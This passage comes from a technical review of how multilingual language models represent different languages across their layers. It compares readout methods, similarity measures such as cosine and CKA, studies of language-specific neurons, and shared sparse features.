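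The French and Spanish results give the original interpretation some further support. If length alone determined which answers the lower layers favored, French and Spanish answers should have scored below English ones, but they scored about as well. Features that respond to the same word in related languages could have contributed, but so could shared numerals and spellings.

This result supports a weaker claim, that predictions read from LLaMA 2's upper layers favour English more than those read from its lower layers, but it does not show that the lower layers hold the features that languages share. A readout can be neutral between languages because the layer represents the meaning of both texts in the same way, or because it represents the meaning of neither. The first-layer scores on MPS-Rea fit the second explanation better. A low score in the upper layers also does not mean that shared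 features are missing there. The readout shows which next token a state favours, and the state may contain much other information that the final step does not use.

### Controls that would decide between the explanations

Changing the test could separate the effect of shared features from the effects of length and language preference. The table lists the result each explanation predicts.

| Change to the test | If the lower layers hold shared features and can reason | If length and a preference for English explain the scores |
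|---|---|---|
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | First-layer scores on MPS-Rea drop towards chance | First-layer scores stay about the same |
| Translate a wrong option and leave the correct one in English | Scores do not rise above the English ones | Scores rise above the English ones as depth increases |
| Translate every option | Scores still fall with depth | Scores follow roughly the same course as in English |
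| Adjust for length | First-layer scores stay well above chance on MPS-Rea | First-layer scores move towards chance on both sets |
| Train a readout for each layer | Lower layers still do well on translated answers | Lower layers score close to chance |

Replacing the question is the easiest of these checks to run. A reader can spot most mistakes in MPS-Rea only by knowing the story, so a layer that scores 44.8 per cent without the right question cannot be reasoning about it.

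The adjustment for length needs care when the options are in different languages. EleutherAI describes three corrections. Dividing the score by the number of tokens would favor Thai, because its words split into many pieces and the later pieces are often easy to predict. Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, would also favor Thai, since a Thai letter takes three bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one. The third correction subtracts the score that the option gets without the question. This removes most of the effect of length and rare words, but an English prompt would still raise the scores of English options more than the others. Subtracting the option's score after an unrelated English question instead would also correct for this.

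The tuned lens is a trained readout that learns to imitate the last layer, so if that layer favours English, the lens may show the same preference at lower layers that do not have it. Training the lens on text that switches between the five languages would reduce the problem. Some evidence suggests that a tuned lens reads what the model itself uses. When Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the states of a small model, the directions that mattered most to the lens also mattered most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at the layer they reported in detail.

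Chua and colleagues in effect ran two of the controls by translating a wrong option and by translating all the options. Both results favour a preference for English as the explanation, but they cover only the models' final answers on MMLU. Repeating the two controls at every layer of LLaMA 2 would require little more than the original questions and translations of the wrong options.

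## At which depth are different languages represented most alike?

Most researchers who compare translations at every layer find that the model's internal vectors for them are most similar in the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues plotted LLaMA 2's vectors only at the first and last layers, so their plots could not show a peak in the middle. Some researchers find the greatest similarity in the early layers, and others find that languages remain clearly separate at every depth. These findings differ partly because researchers define similarity differently.

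### Cosine, retrieval and kernel alignment

To compare two sentences, researchers need one vector for each, but a layer produces a vector for every token. Some take the last token's vector, and others average all the tokens' vectors. A language model processes text from left to right, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the tokens after it. *MEXA* therefore gives later tokens more weight in the average. In a sentence of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

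The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The cosine is misleading when all the vectors in a layer point in roughly the same direction, which is common in transformers. For example, two sentences might have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). The top is 100 − 1 = 99, each length is √101, and the cosine is 0.98. If every sentence has a first coordinate of about 10, that coordinate doesn't distinguish these two from the rest. Subtracting the two vectors' mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

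A cosine of 0.98 between a sentence and its translation therefore means little until we know the cosine for unrelated sentences. *MEXA* solves this problem with retrieval. It takes 100 English sentences and their translations and computes the cosine between every English sentence and every translation. A pair counts as aligned only if its cosine is higher than that of either sentence with any wrong partner. If the cosines were random, each pair would have a 1 in 199 chance of passing, and the probability of five or more of the 100 passing would be 0.00016. Across nine models, the retrieval scores of different languages correlated on average at 0.90 with the models' test results in those languages. Raw cosines predicted the results less well.

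A related measure, which *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) applies layer by layer, checks whether an English sentence and its translation have the same nearest neighbours, each within its own language. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) extends this idea from the nearest neighbours to all the sentences. For each language, it builds a table of how similar every sentence is to every other sentence in that language, after subtracting the language's mean vector. It then compares the two tables:

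CKA(*X*, *Y*) = HSIC(*X*, *Y*) / √(HSIC(*X*, *X*) × HSIC(*Y*, *Y*))

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, so CKA is the cosine between the tables. CKA is 1 when sentences relate to one another in the same way in both languages, even if all the French vectors are rotated or doubled in length.

These measures can disagree about the same layer. Suppose two English sentences have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their French translations have (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). The first coordinate marks the language and the second the content. The cosine between translations is −0.92, but retrieval works perfectly because the cosine with the wrong sentence is lower still, at −1. CKA is 1 because subtracting each language's mean removes the first coordinate. Even with perfect retrieval and CKA scores, a program could identify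 the language every time from the first coordinate alone.

### The depth of the peak

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between language models' representations of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture of languages. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. The remaining similarity was greatest in the middle layers, including in BLOOM.

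The hypothesis takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain combines meaning from sight, hearing and language. Under the hypothesis, a language model's early layers convert each kind of input into a common space, its middle layers compute in that space, and its late layers turn the result into words. Wu and colleagues found similar overlaps between English and computer code, images and sound. For short sums written in digits and in English words, similarity was highest somewhat earlier, in the early-middle layers.

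Other measures also suggest that languages are represented most alike in the middle layers. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) compared English and Korean versions of questions at the point where the model starts reasoning. Mean-centred cosine similarity rose in the middle layers of every version of the model, whether or not it was trained on tasks that mixed the two languages. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gave English book passages to one model and their German translations to another, then compared the nearest neighbours of their activations. The neighbours agreed only weakly, but the two models' middle layers resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers.

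The main exception is the study of colour names by Loyola and colleagues. They computed CKA between languages in six models and found that it was highest in the early layers and fell with depth. Scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 across layers and models. The result may reflect the material, since the names are short, such as "verde oscuro" for dark green, and the researchers averaged the vectors of all their tokens. A sentence needs several rounds of attention before its vectors can represent who did what, but a colour name needs much less.

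CKA may also give early layers higher scores here because it ignores where each language's vectors lie, so it can be high even if the model has not yet connected "rouge" with "red". The colour study is therefore good evidence that early layers arrange some word meanings similarly across languages, but weaker evidence that they represent whole sentences similarly.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

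Much of the current work on the middle layers goes back to Wendler and colleagues, who asked whether Llama 2 translates other languages into English internally. They used early readout, but some tokens belong to more than one language. For example, "an" is a common token in English, French and German. They therefore chose 139 Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. They kept 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words after discarding every word that began with the same token as its English translation.

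They built three tasks from these words. The first used translation prompts like the one that ended with "fleur". In the second, the model had to repeat a word in the same language. In the third, it had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about an object used to play soccer and basketball, where the answer is "ball". For each task, they read out the state at the prompt's last token at every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct word and its English equivalent.

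With Chinese as the output language, the translation and gap-filling tasks gave the same sequence in all three sizes of Llama 2. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, while Chinese grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues divided this into three phases:

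| Layers | Uncertainty of the readout | More probable word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

If all 32,000 tokens were equally probable, the uncertainty would be 15 bits, so the readout from the first 40 layers contains almost no information about the next word. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of readout on the same models, and their highest scores for translated answers came from the lower layers. The prompts differ, but this is another reason to doubt that those scores measured multilingual reasoning.

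Another measurement led Wendler and colleagues to reject the idea that the model literally translates the French word into English and then into Chinese. They calculated how closely each state points towards the vectors for output words, on a scale where a typical output word scores 100 per cent. The figure stayed near 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to about 30 per cent. During the English phase, therefore, most of the state lay in directions that have little effect on the readout and could hold context or the language of the answer.

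They proposed instead that the middle layers work with concepts. The vector for the concept of a flower lies near the output vectors for "flower", "fleur" and 花, but nearest to the English one, because the training data contained much more English. The readout then gives "flower" although the model has not produced an English sentence. In their words, the common language consists of "concepts that are biased toward English".

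The repetition task complicates this account because copying a word does not require knowing its meaning, yet English still came first in most languages. In Chinese, the correct word rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspected that the vocabulary explained this difference. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words. The detour through English may be smaller when a language has its own token for the word.

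### English, or only nearest to English?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readout of earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. More generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya, a model trained on 23 languages, prepositions and articles rarely did.

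The share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma 2, 69 in Mixtral, 55 in Llama 3.1 and 41 in Aya. More multilingual training may explain Aya's low figure, but it doesn't explain why Mixtral's was higher than Llama 3.1's, since French and German are well represented in the training of both. In Dutch and the other European languages, some of the matches are words spelled the same in English, such as "water", so they can't be attributed to one language or the other.

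Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal states by adding a *steering vector*, for example the state for "love" minus the state for "hate", while the models wrote in a language other than English. Vectors made from English text were better at producing the intended topic than vectors made from text in the output language. They argued that in a language-neutral space, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

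This argument is incomplete, because a model that has seen far more English may compute a cleaner vector from English text even if the space is neutral. The advantage of English is also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues changed the tone of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3 with the words "Good" and "Bad" and their Spanish and Chinese equivalents. The English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text. Schut and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains part of the disagreement with Wendler and colleagues, who studied single words with one correct answer instead of open-ended writing.

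One of their own experiments fits the concept account well. They assumed that the state for a question about Canada's capital is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language:

state(English question) = Ottawa + English
state(Dutch question) = Ottawa + Dutch

A weighted average of the two states should then keep Ottawa and mix only the languages. The models still answered correctly about as often as before, and the main change was in the output language. They also tended to answer in English, which suggests that the bias towards English lies at least partly in the language component.

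Qian and Scherrer found a similar separation in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They copied the state from a successful translation into English into a failing translation into another language. Doing this at layer 16 switched most outputs to English and raised the match with the English reference translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 points at layer 15. A state from an unrelated sentence had the same effect. The source sentence's content began to matter only at layer 17. An English word in the readout may therefore reflect both a general default towards English and a concept that is not specific to English.

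The language closest to the shared space varies between models with different training data, so the space is not English itself. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2 were closer to Chinese words than to English words, even when the model read English text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports a mixture of English and Japanese in models adapted to Japanese, with proportions that depend on which of the two is closer to the output language. In BLOOM, no language dominated the middle layers, and the most probable tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet translations were most alike in the middle of BLOOM too, so languages can share a space that early readout cannot express in the words of any language.

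Early readout may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, used three methods to identify the language of the same internal states: early readout, the tuned lens and a cloud method. The cloud method fits a cloud of points to each language's vectors at each layer, then calculates which cloud a new vector most probably belongs to. On exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, early readout gave English much more probability than the cloud method did. The gap was especially wide between half and three quarters of the way through models such as Llama 3.1. The tuned lens favoured the language of the question, perhaps because it is trained to imitate the final output.

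Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method is right, because nobody knows a state's true internal language, or whether it has one. The methods also measure different properties, so a vector can lie among the French vectors and still give "flower" when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The available evidence suggests that the shared space lies nearest to the main training language rather than consisting of it, but how near depends on the model and the method.

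### Models that separate languages with depth

In *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Basirat (2025) reached a different conclusion by comparing models with human learners. Some theories of bilingualism distinguish three types of learners. Coordinate learners acquire languages in different settings, such as home and school, and keep them in separate systems. Sub-coordinate learners understand a second language by translating it into their first. Compound learners acquire both languages in the same setting and build one shared system.

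Basirat looked for corresponding patterns in 1,000 sentences in each of 21 languages. Two of the models, BLOOM and mGPT, are *decoder-only*, the same general design as Llama 2, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. At every layer, Basirat trained a small classifier to identify the language of a token from its vector and calculated the information available to it:

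usable information = 1 − (uncertainty with the vector / uncertainty without it)

A value of 0 means that the vector does not help, and 1 means that it removes all uncertainty. In both decoder-only models, the value rose with depth, even for languages that were not in the training data, though it stayed lower for them. Basirat concluded that these models resemble coordinate learners and develop an increasingly separate space for each language. The encoder-only models, such as multilingual BERT, mixed languages more in their middle layers.

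The study found little sign of sub-coordinate learning. In the decoder-only models, the vectors of other languages were relatively close to the English ones in the lower layers and furthest from them around the middle, where an English-centred model should bring them closest. In the top layers, the vectors moved back towards English in mGPT and sharply away from it in BLOOM.

The t-SNE plots of BLOOM closely resemble those that Chen and colleagues made for LLaMA 2. Languages overlap considerably in the lower layers and are almost completely separate in the upper ones. Since the two studies used different models and texts, this pattern is probably not specific to LLaMA 2.

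But the classifier measures whether the languages can be told apart, not whether translations are alike. In the earlier example with two English and two French sentences, suppose the first coordinates grow from 5 and −5 to 50 and −50 in a deeper layer. The languages are then ten times further apart, but the second coordinate still matches perfectly, so the retrieval and CKA scores don't change. Such growth would reconcile Basirat's result with the peak that Wu and colleagues found in a larger version of BLOOM.

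Basirat also found that information about a word's part of speech peaked around the middle layers. In the decoder-only models, information about part of speech and language together kept rising, which Basirat took as evidence that these models represent grammar separately for each language. But the combined figure would also rise if only the language became easier to identify, so it does not rule out a shared representation of nouns and verbs.

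The language clusters that Martins and Dunn found in Llama 3.2 1B overlapped a little more at layer 8 than at layer 16, but even at layer 8 about 99 per cent of sentences were closest to their own language's average. Each average covers hundreds of thousands of sentences, so their individual content largely cancels out. Distance from that average therefore measures how strongly a sentence's representation reflects its language, and is weak evidence of whether the sentence lies near its translation. Wording does affect this distance. Sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", mostly fell between the two clusters.

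### Why the two ends are not enough

Suppose the similarity between translations, after correction for unrelated sentences, is 0.2 at layer 1, 0.7 at layer 16 and 0.1 at layer 32. Someone who measured only the first and last layers would see a small decline and wrongly conclude that languages are most alike at layer 1. Chen and colleagues' plots show only the first and last layers, so they could miss a peak like this. Their test scores cover every layer, but they come from early readout, which does not measure the similarity of translations.

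With Bayazit and colleagues' cloud method, a state's language was fairly clear at the start of Llama 2. The languages became much harder to tell apart within the first layers, then more distinct again through the middle and late layers. This gives some support to the idea that languages mix early in Llama 2, but a state that is hard to assign to a language need not resemble the state for the same text in another language. The pattern also differed between models. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, the languages remained mixed until late in the network, while in OLMo 2 they were distinct almost throughout.

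### High similarity without shared parts

Even a reliable peak would not prove that languages use the same features. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan et al., 2026) compared small models that had each learned only one language and shared no weights, vocabulary or training text. On translations of the same sentences, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 over 36 language pairs. Shuffling the sentences so that they no longer matched lowered the average to 0.17. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. The English–French score stayed nearly constant from the first layer to the last.

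These models cannot share features in the sense of using the same units, so the similarity must come from the languages and what people write about in them. Similarity between French and English inside one multilingual model could have the same source. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a few strongly varying directions can dominate CKA and that wider and deeper networks tend to score higher. A difference in CKA between two models may therefore have little to do with language.

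The researchers could still use this similarity. They found one rotation that turned the English model's vectors into the German model's coordinates, then inserted a rotated English state into the German model as it completed a sentence about a capital city. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer. In a single multilingual network, later layers could use French and English states in the same way only if the states were already in compatible coordinates or earlier layers converted them. Cosine and retrieval can distinguish compatible from incompatible coordinates, but CKA cannot because it ignores rotations.

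Retrieval tests have their own weakness with mathematical text, because they could match a problem to its translation by the shared numerals alone. Wu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they compared English sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning. For a sentence such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they swapped the two names in the description, which made it wrong without changing its words. In the Llama models, the sentence was closer to the correct description than to the altered one, while BLOOM did little better than chance. A comparable test for word problems would use translations that contain the same numbers but describe different calculations.

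## Which neurons and sparse features are shared, and at what depth?

Two languages can have similar vectors at a layer without using the same parts of it, as Zhou and colleagues showed with separately trained models. Other researchers therefore record which languages activate each of a layer's neurons or sparse features. In the main neuron studies, from 2024, language-specific neurons are near the input and the output. Later studies of sparse features differ on whether languages share the most features in the early or middle layers.

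### Measuring how evenly a unit fires

A neuron in these studies is one unit of a layer's feed-forward step. It computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes the sum through a function that suppresses negative values. If the result is above zero, the neuron counts as active and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that result, to the residual stream. LLaMA 2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons, or 28,700 per layer.

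Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the usual way of classifying them. They ran text in several languages through a model and recorded the fraction of tokens in each language on which a neuron was active. Dividing these fractions by their sum gives each language's share of the firing. They then calculated the entropy of the shares, which is high when the shares are even and low when one language dominates. Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

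score = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p<sub>L</sub>* ln *p<sub>L</sub>*) / ln *L*

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of language *k*, and *L* is the number of languages.

Suppose there are five languages and a feature is active on 10 per cent of the tokens in each. Each language's share is 0.2, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, and the score is 1. Another feature is active on 36 per cent of English tokens and 1 per cent of the tokens in each other language. Its shares are 0.9 for English and 0.025 for each of the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.464 and a score of 0.464 / 1.61, or about 0.29. A feature that is active in only two of the five languages, and equally so in both, scores 0.43.

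The score does not reflect how often a feature fires. A feature active on 0.36 per cent of English tokens and 0.01 per cent of the others would also score 0.29, though its few activations might be noise. Researchers therefore also require a minimum firing frequency. For the 70B model, Tang and colleagues kept only neurons active on more than 51.5 per cent of tokens in at least one language.

The score also does not measure whether a unit responds to the same content in each language, as a language-general feature must. A neuron that responds to "chocolate" in English and to the word for "Tuesday" in French could fire equally often in both languages and score 1.

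### Language-specific neurons near the input and output

Tang and colleagues ran LLaMA 2 and other models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. They classed the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, which gave about 23,000 in the 70B model. Their cut-off determined this total, but not how the neurons were distributed across layers. Layer 2 contained about 7,000, roughly a quarter of its neurons. Layers 5 to 47 contained about 100 each. The number then rose gradually, to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers.

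To explain this distribution, the researchers compared the model's vectors for translated texts at every layer. Similarity rose quickly through the bottom layers, peaked and then declined, roughly the reverse of the counts of language-specific neurons. They concluded that the bottom layers need many of these neurons to convert each language into a shared representation, and that the top layers need them to choose words in the output language. On this account, the weights of layer 2 are highly specialised because they help to produce a less language-specific representation.

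A training experiment fits this division of work. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, taught Javanese to LLaMA 2 7B by training only some of its layers. Training the layers nearest the input improved translation from Javanese, and training those nearest the output improved translation into it.

These counts come from the same model family that Chen and colleagues tested. They are evidence against the idea that the very first layers are the most neutral between languages. They are more compatible with the broader claim about the lower half of the network, because layers 5 to 40 of the 70B model contain very few language-specific neurons. But the other neurons in those layers aren't necessarily language-general, since the entropy score doesn't measure what they respond to.

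Tang and colleagues also switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. GPT-4 graded the 70B model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Switching off the French neurons lowered the grade from 4.19 to 2.50 in French and from 3.51 to 2.29 in Spanish. Many of these neurons therefore matter to related languages too. In one example, the model had to describe the view from Mount Everest in Simplified Chinese, but without the neurons for that language it answered in a mixture of English and traditional Chinese characters.

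The traditional characters suggest that some of these neurons respond to a script more than to a language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by rewriting Hindi and other languages in Latin letters and repeating the search for language-specific units. In Llama 3.2 1B, the original and rewritten versions shared few units, although the words and their order were the same. The overlap, meaning the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was typically below 0.3. For neurons, it peaked at about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16. Shuffling the words of each sentence made much less difference, and in Chinese, Japanese and Thai the overlap with the original units often exceeded 0.7.

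The entropy method therefore seems to pick out many units that respond to particular characters or tokens. This may partly explain why so many of them are in layer 2, where the state is still close to the token's identity.

### Neurons that matter in every language

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, selected neurons by their effect rather than their firing rate. They removed one neuron at a time and measured how much the layer's output vector changed. A neuron counted as French if the change exceeded a threshold for every French document in the sample. The method also covers the attention steps, which Tang and colleagues left out.

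In Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA 2, switching off the language-specific neurons, about 0.13 per cent of all neurons, almost eliminated the ability to summarise text in languages other than English. The average score for French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect. Zhao and colleagues then divided the network into layers for understanding the question, solving the task and generating the answer. Switching off the language-specific neurons in the understanding layers lowered Vicuna's reading-comprehension score by 7.9 points in other languages and by 0.5 in English.

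They ran a similar test on MGSM with Mistral, another seven-billion-parameter model. They switched off the language-specific neurons everywhere except in the attention steps of the task-solving layers. The English score stayed at about 46 per cent, but the average for the other languages fell from 26.3 to 18.3 per cent. Weaknesses near the input or output can therefore lower a mathematics score in Chinese or Russian even if the middle of the network handles the problem well.

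The evidence for three separate stages is weaker. Zhao and colleagues set the boundaries between them using the Chinese version of the same reading-comprehension test, so the test isn't an independent check on those boundaries. Their rule can also label a neuron French even if it is important in other languages. When they switched off the neurons in Vicuna's task-solving layers, reading comprehension fell by about 15 points in other languages and 16 in English. They took this as evidence that the model solves tasks in English, but removing neurons used in all languages would have the same effect.

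In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, the same questions in ten languages. Each question was whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded whether each neuron was active at a question's last token in all ten languages, several, one or none. Switching off the neurons active in all ten, about 10 per cent of the total, lowered accuracy from 53.8 to 16.7 per cent in English and from 41.8 to 3.5 per cent in German. Switching off the neurons active in only one language barely changed accuracy.

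These shared neurons are clearly important, but perhaps not because they carry the meaning of the sentences. The task has three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third right. A score of 3.5 per cent suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving any of the permitted answers.

Wang and colleagues define language-specific neurons differently from the other two studies, so their finding that these neurons are dispensable doesn't necessarily contradict the others' results. They classified neurons separately for each question, and almost no neuron stayed in the same class throughout a test. A neuron that happens to fire only in German on one question is much less important to German than one that fires on more than half of all German tokens.

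### Features that languages share in the early layers

Later researchers applied similar measures to sparse autoencoder features. In *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) reported the result closest to Chen and colleagues' claim about LLaMA 2. They trained autoencoders on layers 5, 13 and 21 of Google's 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and calculated each feature's entropy from its activations in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

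Shared features dominated the early layer. The middle layer had both shared features and features specific to each of the five languages. Harrasse and colleagues concluded that the early layers are the most multilingual. They also argued that the middle layers are not centred on English, because many features there still serve several languages.

This is better evidence for early sharing than Chen and colleagues' plots, where shared spelling could bring English, French and Spanish together. Arabic and Chinese have no letters in common with English, and the entropy of a feature does not depend on which answer the model prefers. But layer 5 of 26 is already at a relative depth of 0.19, about the same as layer 6 in LLaMA 2 7B or layer 15 in the 70B model. By that depth, Tang and colleagues' counts of language-specific neurons in the 70B model had already fallen to their lowest level. Gemma could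 therefore convert separate languages to shared features in its first four layers, which the study did not examine. The study also covered only three layers, so it could not detect a peak at layer 8 or 10. Harrasse and colleagues later used another kind of feature in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* and placed the shared space in the middle layers.

The Gemma study also looked at why the model does worse in Arabic. In the test task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model must name the recipient. It scored 50 per cent in Arabic, about the same as guessing between the two names. Harrasse and colleagues attributed this to words splitting into many tokens and to weak activation of features. Adding a steering vector from the same task in another language, such as French, improved the Arabic results, especially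 in early layers, and moved the Arabic states towards the region that the languages share.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* covers every layer of a model, but counts only very common features. It adapts Tang and colleagues' method to Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, using autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer. To be counted, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and in at least 98 per cent of text samples, in at least one of 15 languages. The researchers assigned each of these features to every language in which it was active at least half as often as in its most active language. For example, a feature active on 30 per cent of Spanish tokens, 20 per cent of Portuguese tokens and 5 per cent of Thai tokens would belong to Spanish and Portuguese.

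| Number of languages | Where most of the features are |
|---|---|
| 1 | Middle to late layers |
| 2 to 8 | Middle to late layers |
| 9 to 15 | Early to middle layers |

In total, 540 features belonged to one language and 503 to more than one. The study reports that language-specific neurons in this model are also concentrated in the middle to late layers, so the large group of such neurons that Tang and colleagues found in layer 2 may depend on the model.

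The filters removed all but about 1,000 of the model's two million features. A feature for chocolate could not pass, because few texts mention chocolate and none do so in every tenth token. Articles, word endings and punctuation marks are common enough to pass. This matches the study's descriptions of the language-specific features, which respond to parts of words, function words and punctuation in early layers, and to phrases and then whole sentences in later layers. The study provides good evidence about the most frequent features, but little about where languages share the less common features that distinguish one word problem from another.

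The feature descriptions may also be too narrow, because a language model wrote each one from only the 40 passages that activated the feature most strongly. It described some Korean features as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But each of these features is active on more than a tenth of the tokens in the Korean sample, so it must also respond to much text about other subjects.

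Changing the features' strength showed that the model uses them. Suppressing one language's features raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) mainly in that language, while suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages raised it in every language. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose from 40.1 to 44.1 in English and from 49.4 to 61.8 in Chinese.

### Features that languages share in the middle layers

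*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, looked for features connected with one kind of content. The team used toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages, with about 5,000 examples per language. At each layer of two Qwen3 models, they ranked the features by how much more often they fired on toxic texts:

difference = share of toxic texts that activate the feature − share of harmless texts that activate it

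They then took the ten highest features for each language and compared the lists. If English and Russian share four features, their lists contain 16 different features in total, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers of both models. It was higher between European languages than between more distant ones, and somewhat higher in the larger model.

The subtraction makes this a better test of shared meaning than firing rates alone, because a feature that fires on toxic and harmless texts alike, such as one for commas, gets a difference near zero and stays off the lists. The team then classified a text as toxic if any of a few selected features fired on it. Features selected with English examples detected toxic texts well in many other languages.

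Low overlap in the early layers is harder to interpret. The English classifier worked best in a narrow band of middle to late layers. If an early layer has no general feature for toxicity in any language, its top ten features will be for particular insults and other loosely related content, and these are unlikely to match across languages. Early layers could still share features for simpler content, such as the meanings of single words.

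Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that languages share sparse features. To find features, they trained a network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward steps, with 30 million features across all layers. They then grouped the features that mattered most for a sentence about the opposite of "small". In the multilingual groups, 20 of the 27 features were active in English, French and Chinese.

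They then replaced groups of features and checked the output:

| What they replaced | Where the features are | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of an opposite, with that of a synonym | Middle layers, at the last token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| The idea of small size, with that of heat | Early layers, at the word "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
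| The language of the prompt, with another language | First few layers, at the last token | The same answer in the other language |

Lindsey and colleagues took the synonym and heat features from English prompts, and these features also worked in French and Chinese. The model must therefore be able to use the same features for part of the computation in all three languages. The synonym features changed the output only at about four times their normal strength, and this threshold was similar in the three languages.

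The positions of these features suggest that languages share different information in early and middle layers. The size of something described by a single word is available in early layers, while the relation the sentence asks about appears in middle layers. This fits the early peak that Loyola and colleagues found for colour names.

English is still the default output of this circuit, according to Lindsey and colleagues. The shared features for "large" raise the probability of English words more directly than that of French or Chinese words, which depend more on language-specific features. However, this evidence comes from one simple sentence, and the researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

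Across translated paragraphs, languages shared few active features at the beginning and end of the network and more in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially clear when one of the languages was Chinese, which has a different script.

The overlap also increased with the length of the text. This could have been an artifact of the measure, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to fire for irrelevant reasons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a check that compared the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, then the last sentences. The last sentences shared more features, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences shared more. The model therefore seems to build a more specific common representation as it reads.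 Experiments with isolated words or short sentences may miss some of the sharing that appears in longer texts such as word problems.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | What counts as shared | Layers | Most sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrasse and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features with high entropy across five languages | 5, 13 and 21 | Early |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Llama 3.2 1B | Very frequent features that belong to at least 9 of 15 languages | All | Early to middle |
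| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | Features among the ten most typical of toxic text in two languages | All | Middle |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features active in both versions of a paragraph | All | Middle |

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they treat features that are active in almost any text. A feature for commas is active at similar rates in many languages, so it counts as shared in both studies that found the most sharing in earlier layers. The Qwen study removes such features by subtracting the rate for harmless texts. Lindsey and colleagues largely discount them by comparing translations with unrelated paragraphs, which also contain commas. So shared features for punctuation and common grammatical elements may be most numerous in the early layers, and shared features for what a passage is about may be most numerous in the middle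 layers. Nobody has tested this by applying both kinds of count to the same model.

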